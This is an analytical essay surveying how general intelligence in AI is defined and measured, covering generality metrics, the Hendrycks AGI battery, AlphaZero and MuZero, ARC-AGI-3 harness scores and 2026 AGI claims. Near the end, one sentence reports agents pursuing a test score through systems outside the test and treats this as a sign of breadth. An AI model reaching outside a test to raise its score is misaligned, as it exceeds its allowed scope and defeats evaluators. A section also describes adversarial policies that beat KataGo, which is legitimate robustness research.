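Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to find a scale independent of human standards. In his view, a measure needs a definite range of tasks, and the only range that people can meaningfully assess at present is the one that matters to people. A fair comparison should then assume only the knowledge that humans seem to be born with, which he lists as basic expectations about physical objects, beings that pursue goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Test questions should not use words, arrows or the concept of a cat, since people have to learn these. He designed ARC, a set of visual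 puzzles, on these principles.

This definition ignores knowledge that a system already has. An elderly surgeon may learn new techniques more slowly than a student but still be able to solve far more medical problems. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. Legg and Hutter consider whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult and conclude that the answer depends on the time allowed. The adult will usually do better if both must solve a problem immediately, but the child may catch up if both have years to learn.

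Experience is also hard to measure. A language model has read more text than anyone could in a lifetime, but a five-year-old has spent years looking at things, picking them up and dropping them. Comparing how efficiently they learn requires deciding how many pages of text are equivalent to an hour of playing with blocks. Chollet's puzzles reduce this problem by avoiding learned material, but a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles.

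### Separating breadth from level

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposed separate measures for the breadth and level of an agent's ability, because an agent can be high in one and low in the other. Under its definition, an agent is fully general if it can solve every problem up to some difficulty, however low.

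In one example, two agents, A and B, both average 0.625 on six tasks, but B is more general by the paper's definition. Sorting the items by difficulty shows that B is reliable on easy items and fails only as they get harder, while A fails every item in one subject area, including the easy ones. A looks more general when the items are grouped by task, because it gets at least some items right in every task and B fails two tasks completely.

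To calculate this, let ψ(*h*) be the share of problems of difficulty *h* that an agent solves. Its capability is the area under the curve, and its generality is the reciprocal of a quantity called spread:

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

spread *S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²), where *M* = ∫ *h* × ψ(*h*) d*h*

generality = 1 / *S*

*M* is larger when the agent's successes are on harder problems. For a given capability, an agent with a large *M* must have missed easier problems, so its spread is larger too. Three agents with the same capability can have very different generality on problems with difficulties from 0 to 10:

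| Problems solved | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All up to 5, none above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half at every level | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| None up to 5, all above | 5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied these measures to results from 48 people and 12 computer systems on puzzles that involve completing a series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions in the letters did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series built on such progressions and failed easy ones that followed a different pattern. On another benchmark, however, simple learning programs were about as capable as the human participants and more general.

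The measure also differs from the g factor because it applies to one individual at a time. When 496 people attempted a set of mazes, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation in their results. Some of them were still very general, since they solved nearly all the mazes up to a certain difficulty and few harder ones.

Generality scores depend on how researchers measure difficulty. In a test of 419 programs that classify irises by the size of their petals and sepals, a type of decision tree was the most general under one measure of difficulty, and a different kind of program was the most general under another. This is a serious problem for comparing people with machines because, as Moravec's paradox describes, tasks that are easy for one may be hard for the other. The scores also depend on the range of problems tested. A program that could only solve letter series, but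 solved every one up to a moderate difficulty, would get the highest possible generality score on a test of letter series, although it would be narrow in the ordinary sense.

### Comparing machines with people

Google DeepMind's levels of AGI avoid some of these difficulties by comparing systems with people. According to Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, a system is "competent" if it outperforms half of skilled people over a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and evaluating its own work, and "expert" if it outperforms 90% of them. The comparison with *skilled* people makes a large difference, because a program could translate Finnish better than nearly everyone in the world and still be worse than most professional translators. DeepMind's 2025 update still put AI at the "emerging" level, below "competent".

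A percentile measures performance on each task, but it doesn't determine how to combine results from different tasks. A system might beat 95% of skilled people at most tasks and only 10% at the rest. Somebody would then have to decide how many weak areas a competent general system may have.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, list the tasks that DeepMind left unspecified. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of research on how test scores correlate. The theory puts the g factor at the top, broad abilities below it, and many narrow abilities below those. Their test battery covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score.

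| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

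In August 2026 the official page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two OpenAI models, so the scores are no guide to how the best models of late 2026 would do.

An examiner might test memory storage by asking a model to recall an address from earlier in the day or to keep following a format agreed that week. Both models scored zero on this. Hendrycks and colleagues say that users often work around the weakness by giving a model a huge amount of text to reread each time, which is expensive and stops working when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think these make models look more general than they are. People rely on notes too, but most adults can remember what yesterday's conversation was about without rereading a transcript.

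*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the battery measures a wide range of abilities, but not whether a system can apply them under new conditions. The paper does credit the battery with a list of abilities that developers cannot shorten after seeing where their system does badly. Each ability counts for at most 10% of the total, so superhuman performance earns nothing extra. A score of 100% requires mastery of everything tested, and many university graduates would presumably fall short.

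Hendrycks and colleagues do not count physical skill at all. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that a standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and that they left out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half the total weight to sensory and motor ability. A system with full marks for thinking and none for sensing and moving would score 50% by that method.

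### What an average conceals

Both methods add up separate scores, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes of the ten-ability battery, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) gives the example of a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories. Its speed earns it nine points towards AGI even though it can't retain anything new.

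Suppose that one system scores 100, 100, 100, 0 and 0 on five abilities and another scores 60 on all five. Both have a mean of 60, although one of them cannot do two of the five things at all. The geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, separates them sharply:

(100 × 100 × 100 × 0 × 0)^(1/5) = 0

(60 × 60 × 60 × 60 × 60)^(1/5) = 60

A geometric mean has its own problems. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, because neither could store long-term memories, so the score would not show any of the progress between them. A geometric mean is also extremely sensitive to small changes near zero. If GPT-5 had got 1% of the available marks for storing memories instead of none, its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to about 39, while its ordinary average would have risen from 57 to 57.1.

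Which average to use depends on the purpose. An ordinary average suits a collection of separate jobs, where failing at one does not spoil the others. A geometric mean suits a single job that needs every ability, such as running a project for several months. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total, since a system could score 90% and still be severely impaired by amnesia.

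### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no total score could be the single correct one. To rank all minds on one scale, we would have to divide mental work into task types, weight each type, and choose a formula for combining the results. Other choices would be just as reasonable and could produce a very different ranking. For example, a machine without a body could score anywhere from 50% to 100% depending on which of the two weightings of physical skill we use.

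The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, by how many kinds of goals a being can use information to achieve, and in how many kinds of environments. On this definition, general intelligence is a matter of degree along an enormous number of dimensions. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines abilities and weaknesses in ways that people don't. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warned that anyone who expects AI to become just like a person before it becomes superhuman might be caught off guard.

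If intelligence were a single quantity, one mistake that no human would make could show that a machine was far below human level. Critics of image-recognition programs have argued in roughly this way. Researchers can make a usually accurate program completely mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people notice no difference. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people also have blind spots, including optical illusions, that would look ridiculous to a being immune to them. They cite 2019 experiments in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the altered pictures that people cannot see.

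Differences of this kind also appear in language. According to *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations* (2024), language models of the time could give very different answers to two wordings of a question that people would consider equivalent. But people also make errors after irrelevant hints that an algorithm can easily ignore.

The same reasoning applies to brilliant results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a high IQ score cannot show that a machine has wide abilities, even if it is a fair sign of them in a person. So neither a foolish error nor an outstanding result on one kind of task can settle how general a machine is. This seems right about isolated cases, but if a system kept making foolish errors on many kinds of simple task, the errors would be good evidence that its range was limited.

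Some comparisons are possible without a single scale. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities in the battery, and higher on seven, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible standard. They also expect people to remain better than AI at some things, because the two work so differently. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the lack of a single scale. Even without one, a machine that did better than people at every task would be ahead of them under any weighting.

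### Correlated scores

Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses much information if different abilities are only weakly correlated. Among AI models, the correlations seem to be strong. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, one by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac and one by Ren and colleagues, which found that various capabilities correlate highly with how much computation was used in a model's initial training. Models trained with more computation therefore tend to be better at many things.

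A single number is therefore more useful than the argument about strange intelligence might suggest. If a new language model resembles earlier ones, its scores on several benchmarks are a reasonable guide to its score on another. The research group Epoch AI relies on such regularities when it combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index.

As with the g factor in people, the correlations do not show that the models have one general ability. If translation and algebra scores each correlate at 0.9 with training computation and have nothing else in common, they will correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other. Developers who can afford more computation may also have better data and more engineers, which could improve unrelated skills together. A more informative test would compare models trained with the same amount of computation and similar data. If the models that were better at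 algebra were also better at translation, differences in computation could not explain it.

Scores in different areas can also be strongly correlated when abilities are very uneven. Suppose that five models score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 in mathematics and 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in vision. The correlation is perfect, but even the best model is very weak at vision. Chollet makes a related point about physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to do well at swimming and sit-ups, so a statistician could find a general factor for fitness, but even the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus.

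A weakness that all models share would not affect the correlations, because a correlation depends on differences between models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, a weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues consider perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI. If every other model had scored zero too, no one could have detected this weakness from the correlations alone.

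## From game-playing programs to language models

Between 1997 and 2019, engineers tried to make game-playing programs less narrow. From Deep Blue to AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, the programs needed less and less help from people, and their methods came to work for more games. But each trained program still played only one game. The breadth of today's AI models comes mainly from a different kind of training.

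### How four programs chose a move

Deep Blue chose a move by listing its legal moves, the replies to each, the answers to those replies and so on, typically about six moves deep for each side. It scored each final position, then worked backwards, assuming that each player would choose their best move. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of +3 and −2, and another allows replies that lead to +1 and 0. The opponent would pick −2 after the first move and 0 after the second, so the second is better. A program that has already examined the second move can stop examining the first as soon as it finds the −2. Deep Blue used this shortcut and examined about 200 million positions a second, on chips built for chess.

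Deep Blue scored chess positions using a formula with thousands of terms for features such as pawn structure and king safety. Engineers chose the terms and their weights with advice from grandmasters. Making Deep Blue play draughts would have required replacing the formula, the stored openings and the chips.

Nobody managed to write a good formula of this kind for Go, in which a player has about 250 legal moves at a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess. AlphaGo's designers at DeepMind used neural networks instead. They trained one network on about 30 million positions from human games until it could often predict the next move, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. They trained another to estimate who would win from a given position. To choose a move, AlphaGo used the first network to pick out moves worth examining and followed them through many continuations.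 It evaluated the resulting positions partly with the second network and partly by playing quickly to the end of the game. It then made the move it had examined most often. This method could in principle work for other games, but only for those with many records of good human play to learn from.

AlphaZero (2017) needed no human games. It started with the rules and a network with random settings, and played against itself. At each turn the network gave every legal move a first guess, *P*, at how likely it was to be the best. The program then looked ahead hundreds of times, each time following the move with the highest value of

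*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average result of the looks that have followed the move, *n* is the number of those looks, *N* is the number for all moves together, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1 and the program has looked ahead 100 times. Move A has had 90 of the looks, with an average result of 0.55 and a first guess of 0.7. Move B has had ten, with an average of 0.50 and a first guess of 0.3. The formula gives A about 0.63 and B about 0.77. The program therefore looks at B next, because it has hardly examined B, even though B's average is slightly lower.

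After the games, training adjusted the network so that its first guesses better matched the moves the search had ranked highest, and its forecasts better matched the actual results. The improved network made the search stronger, which produced better examples for further training. In chess, AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, the leading conventional program, and still beat it in a 1,000-game match. The same procedure produced the strongest programs of their time in Go and in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

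AlphaZero still needed the rules to work out what position each move would lead to when it looked ahead. MuZero (2019) learned to predict the effects of moves itself. One part of its network turned the current board or screen into a list of numbers. A second part predicted how a move would change the list and whether the move would score points, and a third suggested good moves and estimated the final result. The list had to be good enough for these predictions, but it didn't have to describe the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at its three games and also learned 57 Atari video games. The main version trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, which would take more than ten years to play at normal speed.

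People thus no longer had to supply a whole theory of good chess, but little more than a game and its score. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and AlphaZero's chess network could not play shogi at all. If anything in these experiments was general, it was the laboratory, which could apply its method to a new game and get a strong player a few days later. The method also needed a task that a computer could repeat millions of times with a clear result, which ruled out tasks like negotiating a merger.

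### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Even within one game, these programs were narrower than their victories suggested. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which first appeared in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, a program that learned Go in much the same way as AlphaZero and plays better than any human. Training the opponent took less than 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and the opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still played Go poorly enough that amateurs could beat it.

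An early version of the attack tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon under a scoring rule that computers use, and Go players objected that this was a technicality. In a later version, which was harder to dismiss, the opponent let KataGo surround a small group of the opponent's stones, then surrounded KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo's stones formed a ring, and KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to save them. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the trick by studying the games and then used it to beat top programs without help from a computer.

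Beginners at Go learn to check whether a group of stones is about to be captured, and the same check works for any shape. KataGo seems to have learned something that works for the shapes that come up in the games it plays against itself, where rings of stones are rare because neither side tries to make them. People have blind spots too, but a player who loses a game to a ring will watch for rings in the next one, whereas KataGo repeats the mistake until somebody retrains it. LeCun takes the strength of chess programs as a sign of how specialised humans are, but the Go result suggests that a program's superiority can also be specialised.

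Retraining has helped only partly. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues, including Wang and Gleave, tested three defences: adding ring positions to KataGo's training, training it against a series of new attackers, and replacing its convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a transformer, which can compare distant points directly. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but the researchers then trained new opponents that won at least three-quarters of their games against each defended program, mostly with new kinds of ring. The transformer had the same weakness, which makes self-play a more likely cause than convolutional networks losing track of a long loop of stones.

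### One network for many tasks

A different kind of training produced broader systems. In a 2020 report called *AGI Safety from First Principles*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished a task-based approach to AI from a generalisation-based one. Task-based systems learn each task by training on it, as AlphaZero did. Ngo compared this approach to electricity, which is useful almost everywhere but needs someone to design each appliance. Generalisation-based systems can do new tasks with little or no special training because of what they learned on other tasks. Humans are his main example. He expected the task-based approach to succeed where data are plentiful, but not for a job such as running a company, because a system could not get enough practice at running companies.

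In a later interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo explained how the different signs of generality fit together. A system that works in a narrow domain can memorise a large number of rules of thumb. If it has to deal with many environments, learn from few examples or carry out a plan lasting months, memorised rules are soon not enough, and it needs some way to get "more out of less".

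Language models are generalisation-based in this sense, although their initial training consists of a single task, predicting the next word. Developers cut a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and show a network the text up to some point. The network gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of *p*, its error is

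−log₂ *p*

The error is 1 bit if the network gave the correct next token a probability of one half, and 10 bits if it gave it 1 in 1,024. The training procedure then changes all the network's settings slightly, in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and moves on to the next piece of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained this way on about 300 billion tokens.

Predicting the next word takes different abilities depending on the text. The word after "the French for cheese is" requires vocabulary, the number after "48 plus 76 makes" requires arithmetic, and the name after "the murderer must be" may depend on 200 pages of plot. The network cannot rely on memorised answers, because most sentences it must continue are new. A setting that captures a rule of addition or grammar reduces the error in thousands of places, so training favours such settings. Users can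 present almost any task as a text to be continued. When given a few English sentences with their French translations, followed by another English sentence, GPT-3 usually translated the last one without any change to its settings.

OpenAI's researchers checked whether GPT-3 had merely memorised its arithmetic. It got about 80% of three-digit additions right after seeing a few examples, but the researchers searched its training text for 2,000 of the test sums and found only 17. So it had learned something about addition in general. It hadn't learned the whole rule that children learn, because it solved only about a quarter of four-digit sums and fewer than a tenth of five-digit ones.

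Developers later added further training, including practice on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. This practice resembles AlphaZero's training, with a correct proof or a working program in place of a win, but it starts from a network that already has some ability in many subjects.

### Mitchell's warning

Melanie Mitchell (2021) doubted that achievements in narrow AI are much evidence of how close general AI is. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, she listed four fallacies that she thought had made researchers overconfident. The first was that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. She noted that people had described Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3 as first steps towards something broader. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had called this reasoning the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart, an engineer,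 compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

The comparison fits Deep Blue very well, because no later system became general by extending its chess formula. It does not fit GPT-3, because OpenAI's later, far more capable models came from scaling up and adding to the same basic approach. GPT-3 already differed from Deep Blue and Watson in 2021 because one trained network could do many things a little, including things its developers had not prepared it for. Improving a system with that property may well lead to a more general one, while excellence at a system's only task is no sign that this will happen.

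Research on narrow tasks has also contributed more to broader AI systems than the narrow systems themselves have. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper about machine translation. Training by trial and error, which DeepMind developed largely on games, is now a standard part of training language models. But Mitchell's argument is about what an achievement shows at the time, and nobody in 2017 could have inferred the breadth of later models from a better translation score.

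Mitchell also argued that systems trained on data often learn shortcuts, which give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and that getting machines to apply what they had learned to new situations was still an unsolved problem. KataGo's rings fit this description. She considered common sense the most important obstacle, but it is harder to test. When OpenAI released *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026, it claimed that the model was substantially better at understanding what users want. Zvi Mowshowitz, however, reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the successor released that November could solve extremely hard problems but struggled badly to work out what a user had asked for. This is one commentator's judgement, although he says that most of the feedback he saw was also negative. If he is right, common sense has lagged behind other abilities, as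 Mitchell expected, even though she was wrong about how far her fallacy extended.

### Unfamiliar games without instructions

Testing Mitchell's doubts about transfer requires tasks that nobody has trained the models to do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, designed such a test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games that the foundation's studio made for it. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to work out the rules by experimenting, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it.

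The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each is meant to be unlike existing video games and unlike the others. In one check, the designers considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. Levels after the first combine ideas from earlier ones. To limit luck, the designers required that random play solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts. Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation withholds the rest so that developers cannot train on them, and uses 55 of these to test commercial models.

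Scores depend on how few actions a player needs. If a typical successful human tester completed a level in *h* actions and an AI system needed *a*, the level score is

(*h* / *a*)²

with a limit slightly above 1 for systems that beat the human figure. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the human gets 1% for the level, and one that takes twice as many gets 25%. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. A system that completed only the first three levels, with twice the human number of actions, would therefore get 6/15 × 25%, or 10%.

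*ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game for the first time completed it. The foundation dropped games that fewer people completed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, and its estimate appears alongside results for the easier public games, but it is a better guide to ordinary performance than the 100%. Because the foundation kept only games that people can complete, the test cannot show whether machines can learn things that people can't.

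At first the best AI models could hardly play. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among them, at 0.50%. Two newer models scored lower that spring, GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Simpler programs had done better on a preview version in 2025. The winner was a small network that learned during play which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58%, mainly by trying a great many actions.

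The foundation's explanation for the models' failure was that language models trained to reason step by step were useful mainly in subjects that their training text covered well and where a computer could check the answers. Human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of a subject in this way. If the explanation was right, unfamiliar games should have remained difficult for the models. But GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how it was connected to the games.

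### Two ways of connecting a model to a game

To play a game, a language model needs a program, called a harness, that sends it each new screen and passes its chosen action back to the game. OpenAI examined the harness because GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, had solved open problems in mathematics but scored badly on simple-looking puzzles. OpenAI found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

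OpenAI then kept the reasoning and had the model summarise the record when it became too long, as its own products do. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Chollet accepted the general point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers settings fair if they are available to every customer and nobody developed them for this benchmark, but rules out any harness that contains knowledge about the games.

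The foundation had good reason to rule these harnesses out. With one from researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness's human designers had supplied a way of playing that suited some games but not the rest.

The foundation now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long records, using features that the company built for its own model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both at six levels of reasoning effort:

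| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. TNW also notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. On the Standard harness, scores rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

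Which score better measures generality depends on whether memory counts as part of the ability. A human tester remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, so the adapter gives the model conditions closer to hers. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, where the model has to choose what to write down. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably count the model's need for the adapter as a weakness in itself.

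### What the scores leave open

In the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could solve the games. Astra may have needed less because its notes recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact shorthand of its own, which it used to plan several actions ahead. MuZero also planned with a model of its game, but it needed billions of frames to learn one, whereas Astra built one during its first attempt at a game. Astra, a broad system, also built its own narrow ones when researchers let it write and run code in a separate experiment. For one maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, another to handle fights and a third to predict the movements of guards.

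The action count leaves out everything Astra learned before the first move, which matters if intelligence is efficiency of learning. Developers could also have trained their models on large numbers of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* says that something similar probably happened with the foundation's two earlier puzzle sets. While solving one of those puzzles, a Google model correctly translated the numbers in the grid into colours without being told which number stood for which colour. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes such training less useful, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data to rule it out.

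Other companies soon reached similar scores. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These scores probably come from adapters too, since the same table lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches its adapter score. Similar results from three companies make it less likely that the success depends on one developer's trick, though all three had the same incentive to prepare for a famous test.

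The table also shows that a model can do well on static puzzles and badly on the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 both scored 96.5% on the foundation's first puzzle set. On the second, Inkling scored 81.7% and Sonnet 83.9%. On the games, Inkling scored 2.55% and Sonnet 72.44%. Different harnesses may explain part of the gap, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from more than one. Even so, anyone who used the puzzle scores to predict how well Inkling would learn an unfamiliar game would have been badly wrong.

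ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games always respond to the same action in the same way, and each has a fixed goal and a definite end. Most work is less predictable and less clearly defined. In a test on real spreadsheets and financial reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

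Some behaviour outside the games is still evidence of breadth. Agents in other 2026 evaluations have pursued a test score through computer systems outside the test, which takes planning across domains. AlphaGo could not have planned this way, because it had no way to represent things outside the game, such as its opponent's sleep.

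## Scientific discovery and the claim that AI is already general

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models such as ChatGPT and Claude were already general, though even the best of them made mistakes in simple arithmetic. They compared the models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but that people could program for many purposes. They expect people to look back on the models of 2023 as the first AGI, much as people now regard ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

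They list five respects in which the models were general: topics, tasks, kinds of input, languages, and the ability to follow new instructions. They consider the last especially important. A user can describe a task that no engineer had in mind, and the model will attempt it without further training. In one case they describe, a user explains that "equiantonyms" are opposites with the same number of letters and asks for some, without giving any examples. *Wet* and *dry* would be a correct answer.

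The comparison with ENIAC is weaker than it looks. Memory limits aside, ENIAC could carry out any calculation that a modern computer can, given enough time, but a language model from 2023 could not have matched its successors by running for longer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also limit their claim to information tasks that people can pose and answer in words and that have a measurable result, which leaves out looking after a toddler and most of a plumber's work.

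### Individual people as the standard

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) made a similar argument in *Nature*, when models were much better. They take individual people as the standard. Nobody is free of error or knows every subject, so a machine can have general intelligence without being perfect or universal. It also doesn't need to work like a brain or be smarter than people.

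Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in a University of California article. At the first, the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals at academic olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and shows competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the first two tiers, and they do not require the third because few people reach it. For the first tier, Johnson cites a March 2025 test in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans.

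Philosophers soon found problems with the argument, many of them in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do, but when critics mention tasks that involve moving about, they reply that requiring these is biased towards humans. Their own definition has the same bias, so they cannot consistently object to that bias only when it counts against the models.

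The individual human is also an ambiguous standard. A nurse who cannot read a balance sheet or speak Korean could learn either, but the first two tiers mostly test what a system can already do. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, object to using the individual as the standard. If human ability comes largely from culture, a fairer comparison might be with a hospital or a laboratory, which would be far harder for a model to match.

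*Turing cycles* (2026) argues that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so the models have it in one sense and lack it in another. This seems right about the question in the Nature article's title, but more specific questions, such as whether a model can keep learning, do have answers.

### The announcements of September 2026

After OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived (Revell 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, it was his second such declaration that year. The first time, he had cited the popularity of AI agents. Huang had a commercial interest in the claim, because OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors.

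OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already called the release the beginning of "the AGI era". He told the newsletter Stratechery that people might one day say AGI was created in this period, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

The AGI Society examined both men's claims and found that neither had named a definition or a test. It then compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, and found that nobody had yet tried some of them on Astra. The results it did find were uneven. OpenAI reported scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests using ordinary computer programs. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by how well a system performs most economically valuable work. Brockman would have needed evidence about many jobs to show that Astra met that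 definition, and neither score provides it.

### Judging a mind by its behaviour

Chen and colleagues argue that we judge other people's intelligence by what they do and say, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous that a big enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the table would have to cover 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word messages, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts that nobody could build it, but argues that correct answers do not by definition make a system intelligent, so we should also consider how it produced them.

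He is right about that, but how language models work is partly evidence in their favour. For example, GPT-3 could not have done arithmetic from stored answers alone.

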